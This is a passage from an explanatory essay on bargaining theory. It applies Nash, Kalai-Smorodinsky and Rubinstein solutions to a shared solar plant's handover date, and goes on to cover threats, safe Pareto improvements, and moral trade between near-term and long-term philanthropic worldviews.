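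The proof uses the same freedom to rescale utilities. Both utilities are rescaled so that each party gains exactly 1 from the deal with the largest product of gains. No other deal can then offer gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between the two deals, with a small enough chance of the new one, would have a larger product than the first deal. If the parties could choose any pair of gains adding up to 2 or less, symmetry and efficiency would give each of them 1. Their real options are a subset of those pairs that includes the deal giving each party 1, so by the independence condition they choose that deal.

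In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher product.

### Which handover date

For the solar plant, with an equal split as the disagreement point, Nash's rule chooses the handover date T that maximises:

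(0.5 − e^(−0.05 × T)) × (e^(−0.01 × T) − 0.5)

The answer is about 32.5 years. Two other well-known rules give slightly earlier dates:

| Rule | Handover after | Impatient party | Patient party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 28.1 years | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 31.4 years | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Nash | 32.5 years | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Each rule reflects a different idea of fairness, and Nash's is based on percentage changes in each party's gain. At 32.5 years, giving the impatient party one more year would raise its gain by about 3% and cut the patient party's gain by about 3%. At any earlier date, the impatient party could point out that a delay would raise its own gain by a larger percentage than it would cut the patient party's.

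Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each party get the same fraction of the most it could gain. The impatient party could gain at most 0.47, from a handover after 69 years, and the patient party at most 0.37, from a handover after 14. A handover after 31.4 years gives each party 62% of its maximum.

The equal-gains rule makes the two gains the same size, so it needs a common unit. The date in the table assumes that having all the energy forever is worth 1 to each party. If a unit of energy today counted as 1 for each party instead, the handover would move to about year 53. An arbitrator who used the rule would have to defend a choice of units, like the planner who adds utilities.

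The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does not depend on the choice of units, but it violates the independence condition. Suppose the plant's charter guaranteed the impatient party all the output for the first 25 years. The Nash date would stay at 32.5, because the charter only rules out dates that the parties would not have chosen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky date would move to about 35.9, because the charter would worsen the patient party's best possible deal, which the rule uses to set that party's share. People disagree about whether this is a flaw. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, mention an old suggestion that a change in the best a party could hope for changes its "levels of aspiration", and so might reasonably change the outcome.

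This dispute makes little difference for the plant. The earliest and latest dates in the table differ by less than five years, and the patient party loses only about 0.03 by moving from one to the other.

### When delay is what hurts

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modelled the haggling, which Nash had left out. One party proposes how to divide a prize. The other can accept or make a counter-offer in the next round, and they take turns until one accepts. Neither gets any of the prize until then.

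Suppose the plant's owners are dividing a single prize and can make one offer a year. The patient party opens by asking for 83.7%. If the impatient party refuses, it can propose a division next year and get 17.1% for itself. But a year's delay makes that worth only 16.3% today, which is exactly what the patient party has left for it, so it accepts at once. Vidal, in *Rubenstein Bargaining Solution*, derives the general formula by working backwards in this way:

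proposer's share = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁ × δ₂)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the fractions of the prize's value that survive one round of delay for the proposer and the other party. If the impatient party makes the opening offer, the patient party still gets 82.9%. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears, and the patient party's share approaches 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or five sixths. Only the ratio of the discount rates matters, so the result would be the same with rates of 0.5% and 0.1%.

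The model does not require constant discount rates. Schweighofer‐Kodritsch (2018), in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, found that a weak form of present bias is enough for a single, efficient equilibrium. Hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, always has this bias.

One can use the shares from the single prize as bargaining weights for the plant. Instead of the plain product, the parties then maximise:

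(impatient party's gain)^(1/6) × (patient party's gain)^(5/6)

This moves the handover forward to about 20.4 years, at which the impatient party gets 0.64 and the patient party 0.82.

Whether the weights are appropriate depends on why the parties want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares bargainers who dislike waiting with bargainers who fear that talks will break down. Suppose the parties keep splitting the output equally while they talk, and a deal stays available however long they take. Each year of talks then reduces the impatient party's gain by about 5% and the patient party's by about 1%, so the weights of one sixth and five sixths follow. But if offers come almost instantly one after another and the main risk is that someone walks out for good, both parties face the same risk and the weights should be equal.

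Real negotiations involve both impatience and a risk of breakdown. If the talks also had a 1% chance each year of collapsing permanently and leaving the equal split in place, the handover would come after about 23.4 years. With a 10% chance, it would come after about 29.6 years, most of the way back to Nash's date. A patient party therefore gains much less from its patience when talks are more likely to collapse. The weights predict the result of hard bargaining but do not justify it, so an arbitrator would need another reason to penalise a party for minding delay.

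The outcome also depends on the form of the offers. *Walrasian Bargaining* examines negotiators who propose prices instead of complete divisions. When offers are frequent, the outcome approaches that of a competitive market, regardless of the negotiators' relative patience during the bargaining. If the plant's owners treated each year's energy as a separate good and traded at market prices, the handover would come after about 35.8 years, later than under any of the rules above. The impatient party would get 0.83 and the patient party 0.70. The impatient party should therefore prefer to bargain over interest rates, while the patient party should prefer to bargain over the handover date.

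Rubinstein's prediction also depends on what happens during the talks. In Busch and Wen's (1995) *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the players' actions determine their income while they disagree. If the players are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, and rational players with complete information may delay agreement. The owners of a working plant could be in this position if either could affect how much energy the other received before a deal.

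People do not bargain exactly as the model predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the results. The explanation that best fit the data includes a bias towards refusing unequal offers, so a patient party that demanded five sixths of a prize might well be refused.

### What caution costs

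Under Nash's rule, risk aversion usually weakens a party. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when the possible agreements involve no risk, each party does better against a more risk-averse opponent. Suppose a risk-neutral party and one with square-root utility divide 90 galaxies and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's rule maximizes the product of their gains in utility, so the risk-neutral party gets 60 galaxies and the risk-averse one gets 30. The risk-averse party's utility rises less with each additional galaxy, so the rule gives more of them to the other party.

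In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from a simple model of haggling. Each player chooses how tough to be, and tougher behaviour makes a breakdown more likely. Equally risk-averse players split the prize equally, but if one player is more risk-averse, that player gets less.

The same effect appears in the sale of an uncertain claim on distant galaxies, where any price between about 2.07 and 4 certain galaxies suited both sides. Nash's rule gives a price of about 3.02 galaxies when the seller has square-root utility and about 2.46 when the seller has logarithmic utility, which is more cautious.

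Roth and Uriel Rothblum found an exception in 1982. Caution can increase a party's share when a deal could leave that party worse off than no deal. Suppose two parties own four galaxies each and consider contributing three each to an expedition that has an even chance of bringing back 20 galaxies and otherwise brings back nothing. Two risk-neutral partners would split the 20 equally. If one partner instead has square-root utility, it would refuse to join for fewer than eight, and Nash's rule gives it about 10.9. The other partner has reason to offer better terms because the cautious one fears ending up with only one galaxy. Caution is therefore less of a disadvantage in negotiating joint gambles than in dividing resources that are already secure.

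### Very unequal parties

So far the plant's owners have had equal holdings. Under Nash's rule, unequal holdings affect the outcome by changing the disagreement point. If the patient party owned 80% of the output, the handover would come after about 12 years. If the impatient party owned 80%, it would come after about 61 years. These differences are far larger than those between the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules, so the parties have more reason to argue about the disagreement point than about which rule to use.

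Tomasik applies the rule to the race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists to control the first general AI. In this illustration, the efficient compromises satisfy:

ecologists' value = 100 − (welfarists' value)² / 100

If each side has an even chance of winning, maximizing the product of their gains gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the disagreement point moves from 50 each to 80 for the ecologists and 20 for the welfarists, and Tomasik puts the compromise at roughly 88 for the ecologists and 34 for the welfarists. The weaker side gains 14 and the stronger side 8, but the stronger side still gets far more of what it wants. Tomasik accepts that "might makes right" in bargains of this kind, even if people would like everyone to have an equal say.

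Giving the ecologists a larger exponent because they are more powerful would count that power twice, since their better odds have already raised their disagreement point. With exponents of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the welfarists would get only about 26.

A weak value system can also gain leverage if it can produce what a stronger one wants using few resources. Tomasik describes a contest between a side that wants staples and a side that wants paperclips, where the paperclip side is twice as powerful. If the two products are unrelated, it seems natural for the staple side to get one third of the resources and the paperclip side two thirds. But suppose the staple side can design staples with room for paperclips inside, while the paperclip side has no equivalent design. The staple side can then offer to include paperclips in exchange for more than a third of the resources.

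Stuart Armstrong's essay *Gains from trade* looks for a rule that suits even more extreme inequality. In its example, a republic that spans the galaxy meets a slug that may own one leaf. If they scale each party's utility from 0 to 1 and maximise the sum, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production goes to the slug. Armstrong proposes a different scale, where 0 is the outcome without a deal and 1 is the outcome with full control over the other party's decisions. Controlling the slug would bring the republic only a leaf, so gaining a leaf counts as 1 on the republic's scale. But controlling the republic would bring the slug a galaxy, so anything less than a galaxy counts for very little on the slug's scale. Maximising the sum then benefits the republic almost exclusively.

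For the equally owned plant, control over the other party's half would be worth 0.5 to each owner, so Armstrong's rule gives the same 40-year handover as the planner with equal weights on the scaled utilities. When ownership is unequal, the rule can produce a deal that one party would do better to refuse. If the impatient party owned a sixth of the plant or less, for example, the patient party would get everything from the first day.

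A reader of the essay found the same problem in a simpler case. Alice and Carol both have linear values, and the rule gives all the resources to whichever of them starts with very slightly more. In another of the reader's examples, Bob is nearly satiated but ends up with 1.9 of the two units that he and Alice brought. The rule magnifies his gains because he has so little left to gain.

Armstrong agreed with these calculations but replied that a party that does not know whom it will meet can expect to gain more than it loses under the rule. This argument might persuade parties who commit before they know anything about each other, but it gives a party that already knows it is the smaller one no reason to join. Armstrong also offered a version that allows only deals from which both sides gain, which would remove the worst outcomes.

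### Bargaining between moral theories

A person can be unsure which of several value systems is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the moral theories a person finds plausible as parties to a bargain. Each theory's exponent in the product is the person's degree of confidence in it.

This approach favours options that score highly under several theories. In one example, each of two theories has a best option that scores 1 under that theory and 0 under the other, while a third option scores 0.7 under both. If the disagreement point is the worst outcome for each theory, the rule selects the third option whenever confidence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%.

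It also limits how much influence a theory can gain from enormous stakes. Making everything a theory values a trillion times more important only changes its units, so the bargain stays the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this protection is incomplete, because a theory in which the person has very little confidence can still prevail if the disagreement point is disastrous by its rival's standards but nearly harmless by its own.

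But it is unclear what "no deal" would mean between two theories in one person's head. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst outcome for each theory, a lottery to pick which theory decides, and doing nothing, but find no uniquely compelling answer. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a default in which the person divides their resources between the theories in proportion to their confidence in each, and spends each share as that theory recommends. The equal split of the solar plant is a default of this kind.

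One example is a donor named Jane who is equally drawn to total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and to anti-natalism, which holds that creating anyone is wrong. Without a bargain, half her money would go to fertility treatment under the first theory and half to contraception under the second, and the two would cancel out. Preventing malaria has some value under both theories, so all the money goes to that under Nash's rule.

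Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main worries concern gambling and how a person groups decisions. When two theories recommend different places to donate, many people want to split the money. Nash's rule can recommend a split, but it then rates a weighted coin toss for the whole sum just as highly, and those people would probably reject the toss. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximising an average of the theories' scores, weighted by confidence. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open.

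### One large bargain or many small ones

The worry about grouping applies equally to bargains between separate parties. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund local homeless people or efforts to prevent human extinction. She splits her confidence evenly between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
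|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over both choices together, each prevails on the choice that matters more to it, and both score 9. If they bargain over each choice separately, the rule recommends a coin toss for each choice, and both theories have an expected score of 0.

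The same is true of the solar plant. If the owners bargained separately over each year's energy, they would split it equally every year and gain nothing. If they bargained separately over each decade, the impatient owner would take roughly the first four and a half years of every decade and the patient owner the rest. Each would get about 0.52, compared with 0.80 and 0.72 from one bargain over the whole future. An agenda that covers only the near future rules out the trades between early and much later years that produce most of the gains.

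Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that the bargain should include every plan that the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both of her questions at once, though no human can settle every choice for the rest of a lifetime. The principle seems sensible, but for the plant it makes the gains depend on how far ahead the owners can commit. Two owners who could each commit for only the next decade would be limited to 0.52.

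### Hiding one's patience

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes. But a party's discount rate is hard for others to observe, and both owners of the plant have reasons to misreport theirs.

Suppose an arbitrator applies Nash's rule to the discount rates the parties report. If only the impatient party lies, reporting 3% instead of 5%, the handover moves from 32.5 to about 41.4 years, and its true payoff rises from 0.80 to 0.87. If only the patient party lies, reporting 2% instead of 1%, the handover comes earlier, at about 22.5 years, and its true payoff rises from 0.72 to 0.80. Each party gains by appearing more like the other, because the rule requires a smaller concession from a party that seems to have less to gain. If both reported 3%, they would appear to have nothing to trade, and the arbitrator would have no reason to replace the equal split.

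When parties bargain over a single prize, each wants to seem patient. Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, studied bargaining when time preferences are not fully known. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* considers a player who does not know which of two discount rates her opponent has. It describes earlier models with frequent offers in which the uninformed player does as badly as she would if she knew she faced the strongest possible opponent. If that result held, a party with a 5% discount rate that could not tell whether its opponent's rate was 5% or 1% would get about a sixth of the prize. It would get this share even if both rates were 5%, in which case the two would have split the prize equally without the uncertainty.

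Some value systems might have to reach a compromise without communicating. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents who live in different parts of a large universe and cannot affect one another. They cooperate because each agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem in which the agents are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances, so each has to estimate both what the others want and which compromise they would choose. The plant's owners can at least look at each other's past borrowing and saving, which is harder to fake than a reported discount rate.

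## What happens without a deal: disagreement points and threats

The date of the solar plant's handover depends heavily on the disagreement point, or what each owner would get if the talks failed. There are at least four candidates for it, and Nash's rule gives a different date for each:

| If the talks fail | Impatient party gets | Patient party gets | Handover under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
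| Equal shares of every year's output | 0.50 | 0.50 | 32.5 years |
| Present holdings, if the patient party owns 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 12.3 years |
| Conflict: ten idle years, then the winner of an even fight takes everything | 0.30 | 0.45 | 29.0 years |
| Acting alone, if either party can stop the other from using the plant | 0 | 0 | 35.8 years |

A disagreement point based on current holdings favours whoever has saved. Patient parties tend to accumulate more over time, as in Becker's model, so the later the talks take place, the more a patient party should want to start from current holdings, while an impatient party should want to start from equal shares.

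A long conflict favours the patient party. If the resources sit idle for ten years, the value of an even chance of winning them falls by 39% for the impatient party and by 10% for the patient one. Tomasik argues that a side's prospects of growth should also count, and compares an early compromise to selling a start-up. A patient party loses less by waiting for better odds, but the odds may get worse. Groupon, for example, turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

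The sides may also disagree about who would win, which Tomasik suggests is one reason animals and countries fight when they could bargain. If each owner of the plant thought it had more than about a 75.5% chance of winning a quick fight that wasted nothing, no handover date would satisfy both. Because their discount rates differ, the owners can be somewhat too optimistic and still reach a deal. With equal rates, talks would fail as soon as the two probabilities added up to more than 100%.

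Each party's fallback, meaning what it can get by acting alone, varies most from case to case. If either owner can block the other, both fallbacks are zero and the impatient party does slightly better than it would with equal shares. Acting alone also tends to favour the impatient party when two donors fund the same cause, as in Trammell's model. The patient party probably has the advantage when the resources are unclaimed and far away, because a party that discounts at 5% has little reason to pay for an expedition that returns nothing for a century.

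### Choosing a threat

So far, the parties have taken their fallbacks as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the bargaining problem to cases where parties can make threats. In his model, each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. The parties then bargain, with the outcome of those commitments as the disagreement point. Nash derived the solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself.

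Suppose the patient party can credibly threaten to shut the plant for 11.75 years and damage it so that it reopens at 90% of capacity. If the owners would split the output equally after that, the threat lowers their fallback payoffs from 0.50 each to 0.25 for the impatient party and 0.40 for the patient one. The agreed handover then comes earlier, after about 29.7 years instead of 32.5. The patient party's payoff rises from 0.72 to 0.74 and the impatient party's falls from 0.80 to 0.77, although the plant never closes.

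The threat works because it hurts the impatient party more, relative to what each side stands to gain from a deal. At the old date, the threat increases the impatient party's gain over its fallback by 82% and the patient party's by only 45%. The impatient party therefore needs the deal more, so it concedes. The same reduction in the impatient party's fallback would help the patient party as long as the patient party's own fallback stayed above about 0.32.

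Delay is a natural weapon for a patient party, and an impatient one can threaten the distant future. If it refuses to help maintain the plant, for example, the plant might fail for good in year 30. The impatient party would lose 0.11 of its equal-split fallback and the patient party 0.37. The handover dates with and without each threat are:

| | Impatient party makes no threat | Impatient party threatens to let the plant fail |
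|---|---|---|
| Patient party makes no threat | 32.5 years | 42.1 years |
| Patient party threatens a shutdown | 29.7 years | 37.4 years |

Each party gets a better date by making its threat, whatever the other side does, so both make their threats. The patient party ends up worse off than if neither had made a threat. The two threats also reduce the fallbacks to 0.15 and 0.07, so both parties would lose far more if negotiations broke down.

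In Nash's model, the parties always agree. The model also assumes that they would carry out their threats if they didn't, which is harder to believe. If the impatient party refused to give in, the patient party would rather keep an equal split worth 0.50 than carry out its threat to shut the plant and get 0.40.

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains how people can escape this problem by limiting their own choices. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Paying more would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Abreu and Pearce's *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015) finds that when parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, enforcing threats is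 much less of a problem than in Nash's original setting.

### How a threat differs from an offer

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difference with Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who does not. If Alice offered to treat her animals better for a fee, Bob could decline and be no worse off. But suppose Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he does not value at all. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he cares about. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

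This test is harder to apply to the plant. An owner that stops paying for maintenance is making a threat if it had a duty to pay. Otherwise, it is only withholding help. The owners would have to agree on those duties before they could agree on what counts as a threat.

### Which moral views lose most

When people carry out threats, the result is far worse according to some moral views than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the danger is greatest for views on which bads outweigh goods. Some people hold such a view because they think suffering matters more than happiness. Others may weigh the two equally but think terrible things take fewer resources to produce than good ones. If a galaxy of suffering is 100 times as bad as a flourishing galaxy is good, threats carried out in 1% of galaxies more than cancel the good in the rest, even if all the rest are flourishing.

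Views that cap value can also be vulnerable to threats, depending on how they combine goods and bads. Suppose a view gives the future at most 100 points for its goods, and one flourishing galaxy is enough to earn them all. People carry out threats in 20 million of the 20 billion galaxies, and the rest flourish. If the view subtracts bads from goods before applying the cap, and doesn't weigh bads much more heavily than goods, the future still scores 100. If it counts goods and bads separately and caps each at 100 points, the total is zero. If it caps only the goods, the total is far below zero.

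Trade can usually satisfy people with satiable values with few resources, but if they count goods and bads separately, no number of additional good galaxies can make up for the bad ones.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. MacAskill warns in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that threats could make the future worse than nothing and may be quite hard to prevent.

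There is very little public research on how to prevent threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill say this is because people are reluctant to share their work widely, since learning about threats can make them more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the subject is important but have not looked into it much themselves.

### Refusing to pay

One possible policy is never to reward a threat. If a threatened shutdown would never get the impatient owner to accept an earlier handover, the patient owner has nothing to gain by making the threat.

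The main doubt about committing to a demand is that the other side can commit too. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by post, whose offers become binding when signed. Each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and if the offers are incompatible, there is no sale. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two such systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can see the other's. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but might avoid making that promise in case the other exploited it by demanding more.

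At the plant, the patient party might have committed to accepting only a handover at 29.7 years or a shutdown, while the impatient party had committed to refusing any handover before 32.5 years. The plant would then shut down, leaving them with 0.40 and 0.25, although both preferred a handover at either date.

### Banning threats

A law against threats would spare the parties this contest, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to one or that it would be stable. In the plant example, the impatient party might object because it gets 0.85 if both owners can make their threats, but 0.80 under a ban. It has reason to support the ban only if it thinks the talks have more than about an 11% chance of failing, or if the patient party compensates it. A ban therefore appeals most to parties that expect to lose from threats or that take the risk of a breakdown seriously.

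### Making failure less harmful

Parties that cannot agree to give up threats might still agree to make failed bargaining less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose changes that leave every party at least as well off, no matter how the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

In the main example, oil is discovered in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to send its army to claim the desert. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war. Each country could instead tell its commission to send only its leader to make the claim, if the other country does the same. If both leaders claim the desert, no war follows, but the commissions must treat this outcome as if it were as bad as war.

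| | Original payoffs | Payoffs the commissions act on | Countries' real payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3 each | −3 each | 1 each |
| Only one claims it | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Neither claims it | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the commissions should make the same choices as before, because they face the same incentives. The only difference is that a clash no longer does any damage. If each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries can see that the change helps them both without knowing these odds or agreeing on a fair division.

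Safe Pareto improvements are useful when parties cannot agree on the disagreement point. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if each side expects the other to back down, there may be no particular compromise that looks attractive to both. A safe Pareto improvement can still benefit them, because it does not depend on whose forecast is right.

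The plant's owners could agree to split the output equally if talks failed, but instruct their negotiators to bargain as if the patient owner would shut the plant. The handover would still come after 29.7 years. The agreement would protect both owners from a shutdown, but the threat would still leave the impatient owner worse off.

The main doubt is whether each side would trust the other to bargain no harder than before. Once war is impossible, each country does better to claim the desert whatever the other does. If the other claims it too, the country gets 1 instead of 0, and if not, it gets 2 instead of 1. Each government therefore has a reason to appoint a more aggressive commission. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects parties to join only if joining gives the others no incentive to raise their demands, and it is still working out what that condition requires.

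DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give a partial answer for computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program makes its usual demand, and if the demands clash, it switches to a better outcome that both programs accept. Each party prefers to use such a program if it does not expect others to punish its willingness to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient deal. This guarantee does little for the plant's owners, because one efficient deal gives a party nothing. It helps much more when conflict would be worse than surrender, as in a devastating war.

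Parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that an accommodating party could accept whichever one the other side proposes, because in many cases every option helps everyone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe improvement on randomly generated games with three to nine actions per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements available in many more games, but it also tended to make bargaining over which one to choose harder.

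## Moral trade between short-term and long-term views

In most of the deals so far, each party wanted energy or galaxies for its own use. People with moral views often also care about what others do with their lives and money, so they can trade changes in behaviour. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he gives 10% of his income to fight poverty. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will start giving 1% of her income to the poor. Neither would have made the change for its own sake, but each thinks the good done by the other's change outweighs the sacrifice.

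Ord defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". The definition covers cases where only one side has a moral reason, such as someone paying a stranger to give up meat. Ord calls a trade "pure" if both sides think the result is morally better.

Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade if they share some other aim. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a gun control charity, but they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, the deal makes sense to both as long as they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

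The main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet, which Ord calls factual trust. Occasional checks can help, and so can a deposit that either side forfeits by breaking the deal. She also has to believe that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Contracts can't help with this, and it is harder to establish in long deals because people can't say what they would otherwise have been doing in 20 years. Counterfactual trust is a serious problem for trade between time horizons. If a donor who cares mostly about the present offers to fund pandemic prevention, a donor who cares about the far future may suspect that the first donor would have funded it anyway, since a pandemic could kill people now alive.

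Some moral views forbid certain acts whatever anyone offers in return. People who think eating meat is always wrong will not eat it in exchange for a donation, however large. They may also care much more about their own conduct than about other people's, and so have less to gain from a trade. Ord replies that if they object to animal suffering, they should see at least some value in other people causing less of it. Strict views can also make trade easier, because people who think it is always wrong to break a promise are reliable partners. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, are less reliable because, as Ord notes, under most forms of consequentialism they should break a deal if it is unenforceable and their reputation is not at risk. Total utilitarians are consequentialists and among the people who care most about the far future, so they may find it hardest to win a partner's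 trust.

### When each side wishes the other agreed

Pelc argues in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that moral trade differs from ordinary trade because a moral trader would rather others shared their values. Victoria would rather everyone shared her view of animals, even if that left her with nobody to trade with. In ordinary trade, someone who likes raspberries benefits from living among people who prefer blueberries, because they can swap. If a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days, that is ordinary trade by Pelc's test, because neither wants to change how the other worships.

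The solar plant deal is ordinary trade by this test too, because the patient owner benefits from a partner's impatience. But people who believe that future generations matter as much as the present one do not welcome indifference to those generations, and would rather persuade indifferent people than trade with them.

Pelc asked more than 4,300 Americans about deals like Rebecca and Christopher's, in which both sides would redirect $100 from opposing causes to a shared one. In the first survey, 86% accepted when the causes were political parties and 73% when they were the two sides of the abortion debate. In the second, during the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, 78% of strong partisans still accepted. The money was hypothetical, though. The most common specific worry in the first survey was that the other person would not keep the deal.

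A website called Repledge tried to arrange such swaps between political donors in 2012, but no trades took place. Ord reports that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the site's legal questions, and presumes those questions led to its closure. Pelc reports that the commission eventually approved the site, but it then lacked the roughly $2 million it needed.

### Near-term and long-term giving

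Donors face a version of this problem when they are unsure how much the far future matters. Under a near-term view, a grant's value might depend on the good it does within about 50 years, and under a long-term view, on how much it improves civilisation's prospects over all later time. Trade between the two views is possible because money is most useful to each in different circumstances.

Suppose a donor splits $100 million equally between a near-term fund and a long-term fund. The next decade is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. On the near-term view, an extra million does the same good in either case, but on the long-term view it does ten times as much good in a dangerous decade as in a safe one. The funds agree that the near-term fund will give the long-term fund $25 million if the decade is dangerous and receive $40 million if it is safe.

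| | Near-term fund: dangerous, safe | Long-term fund: dangerous, safe | Average value to near-term view | Average value to long-term view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | $50m, $50m | $50m, $50m | 50 | 275 |
| Deal | $25m, $90m | $75m, $10m | 57.5 | 380 |

Both gain, even though they agree about the odds and neither minds risk.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, described a deal like this in 2018. Its long-term funds would get more money if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within a century seemed to rise above some level, and its near-term funds would get more if it seemed to fall below another. It also proposed "fairness agreements", in which a donor honours deals that the different worldviews would have made earlier, when they knew less. For example, before knowing which causes would offer the best opportunities, all sides might have agreed to give more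 to whichever turned out to have unusually good ones. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2016, made the related argument that if people with different values did not know which of them would end up rich, they would probably want any rich donor to support several worldviews.

The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *Worldview Diversification* describes its current policy, which is generally to divide money according to how credible it finds each worldview rather than compare them all on one scale. Coefficient Giving accepts that this will not do the most good by any single standard. In 2018 it expected to give at least half of its money to long-term work and about 10% to straightforward charity, such as the programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving expects those recommendations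 to make up a little over 10% of its giving in 2026.

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, calls the approach a fairly imperfect way to approximate the greatest expected value. As one remedy, Sempere considers estimating how much good projects do in different areas, then moving money until the last dollar does equal good in every area and year. This requires a common scale, which Coefficient Giving doubts exists. But part of the criticism holds even without one, because the fixed equal split in the table is worse than the deal by each view's own measure. A donor who refuses to compare the two views should therefore still let them trade.

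### Deals that nobody made

A fairness agreement holds each worldview to a deal it never actually made. Wei Dai's essay *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* shows what such a deal can require. Tom is a total utilitarian who hardly discounts the future. Eve cares about herself and discounts heavily. They think the universe is equally likely to support only about 10^120 computing operations or unimaginably more. They agree that Tom will give Eve his entire $1 million if the universe is the smaller kind, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is the larger. Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom also favors the deal, because resources could do so much more good in the larger universe.

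Tom and Eve can also represent two moral views held by one person, which bargain over that person's choices. The views would have made this deal before the person learned which kind of universe they live in. Dai's best guess is that we live in the smaller kind. If so, the long-term view has already traded away its influence, and the person should now care little about the far future, even though 10^120 operations could still support an enormous number of lives.

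Dai did not accept this conclusion without reservation, and acknowledges in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that a total utilitarian may reject the argument. One philosopher replied that people should honour only the deals that advocates of their moral views would have made in the past with today's evidence. With that evidence, advocates of the long-term view would have known that the universe was small and refused to sell.

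This reply solves Dai's puzzle but seems to rule out too much. Anyone who loses a bet would have refused it had they known the outcome. Under this rule, the deal between the two funds would lapse as soon as anyone learned whether the decade was dangerous, and both would lose the gains they expected.

Fairness agreements follow the opposite rule, because they hold the parties to the deal they would have made in ignorance. If a donor uses these agreements to give long-term causes more money when the risks turn out to be high, then to be consistent they should also accept Dai's conclusion when the universe turns out to be small.

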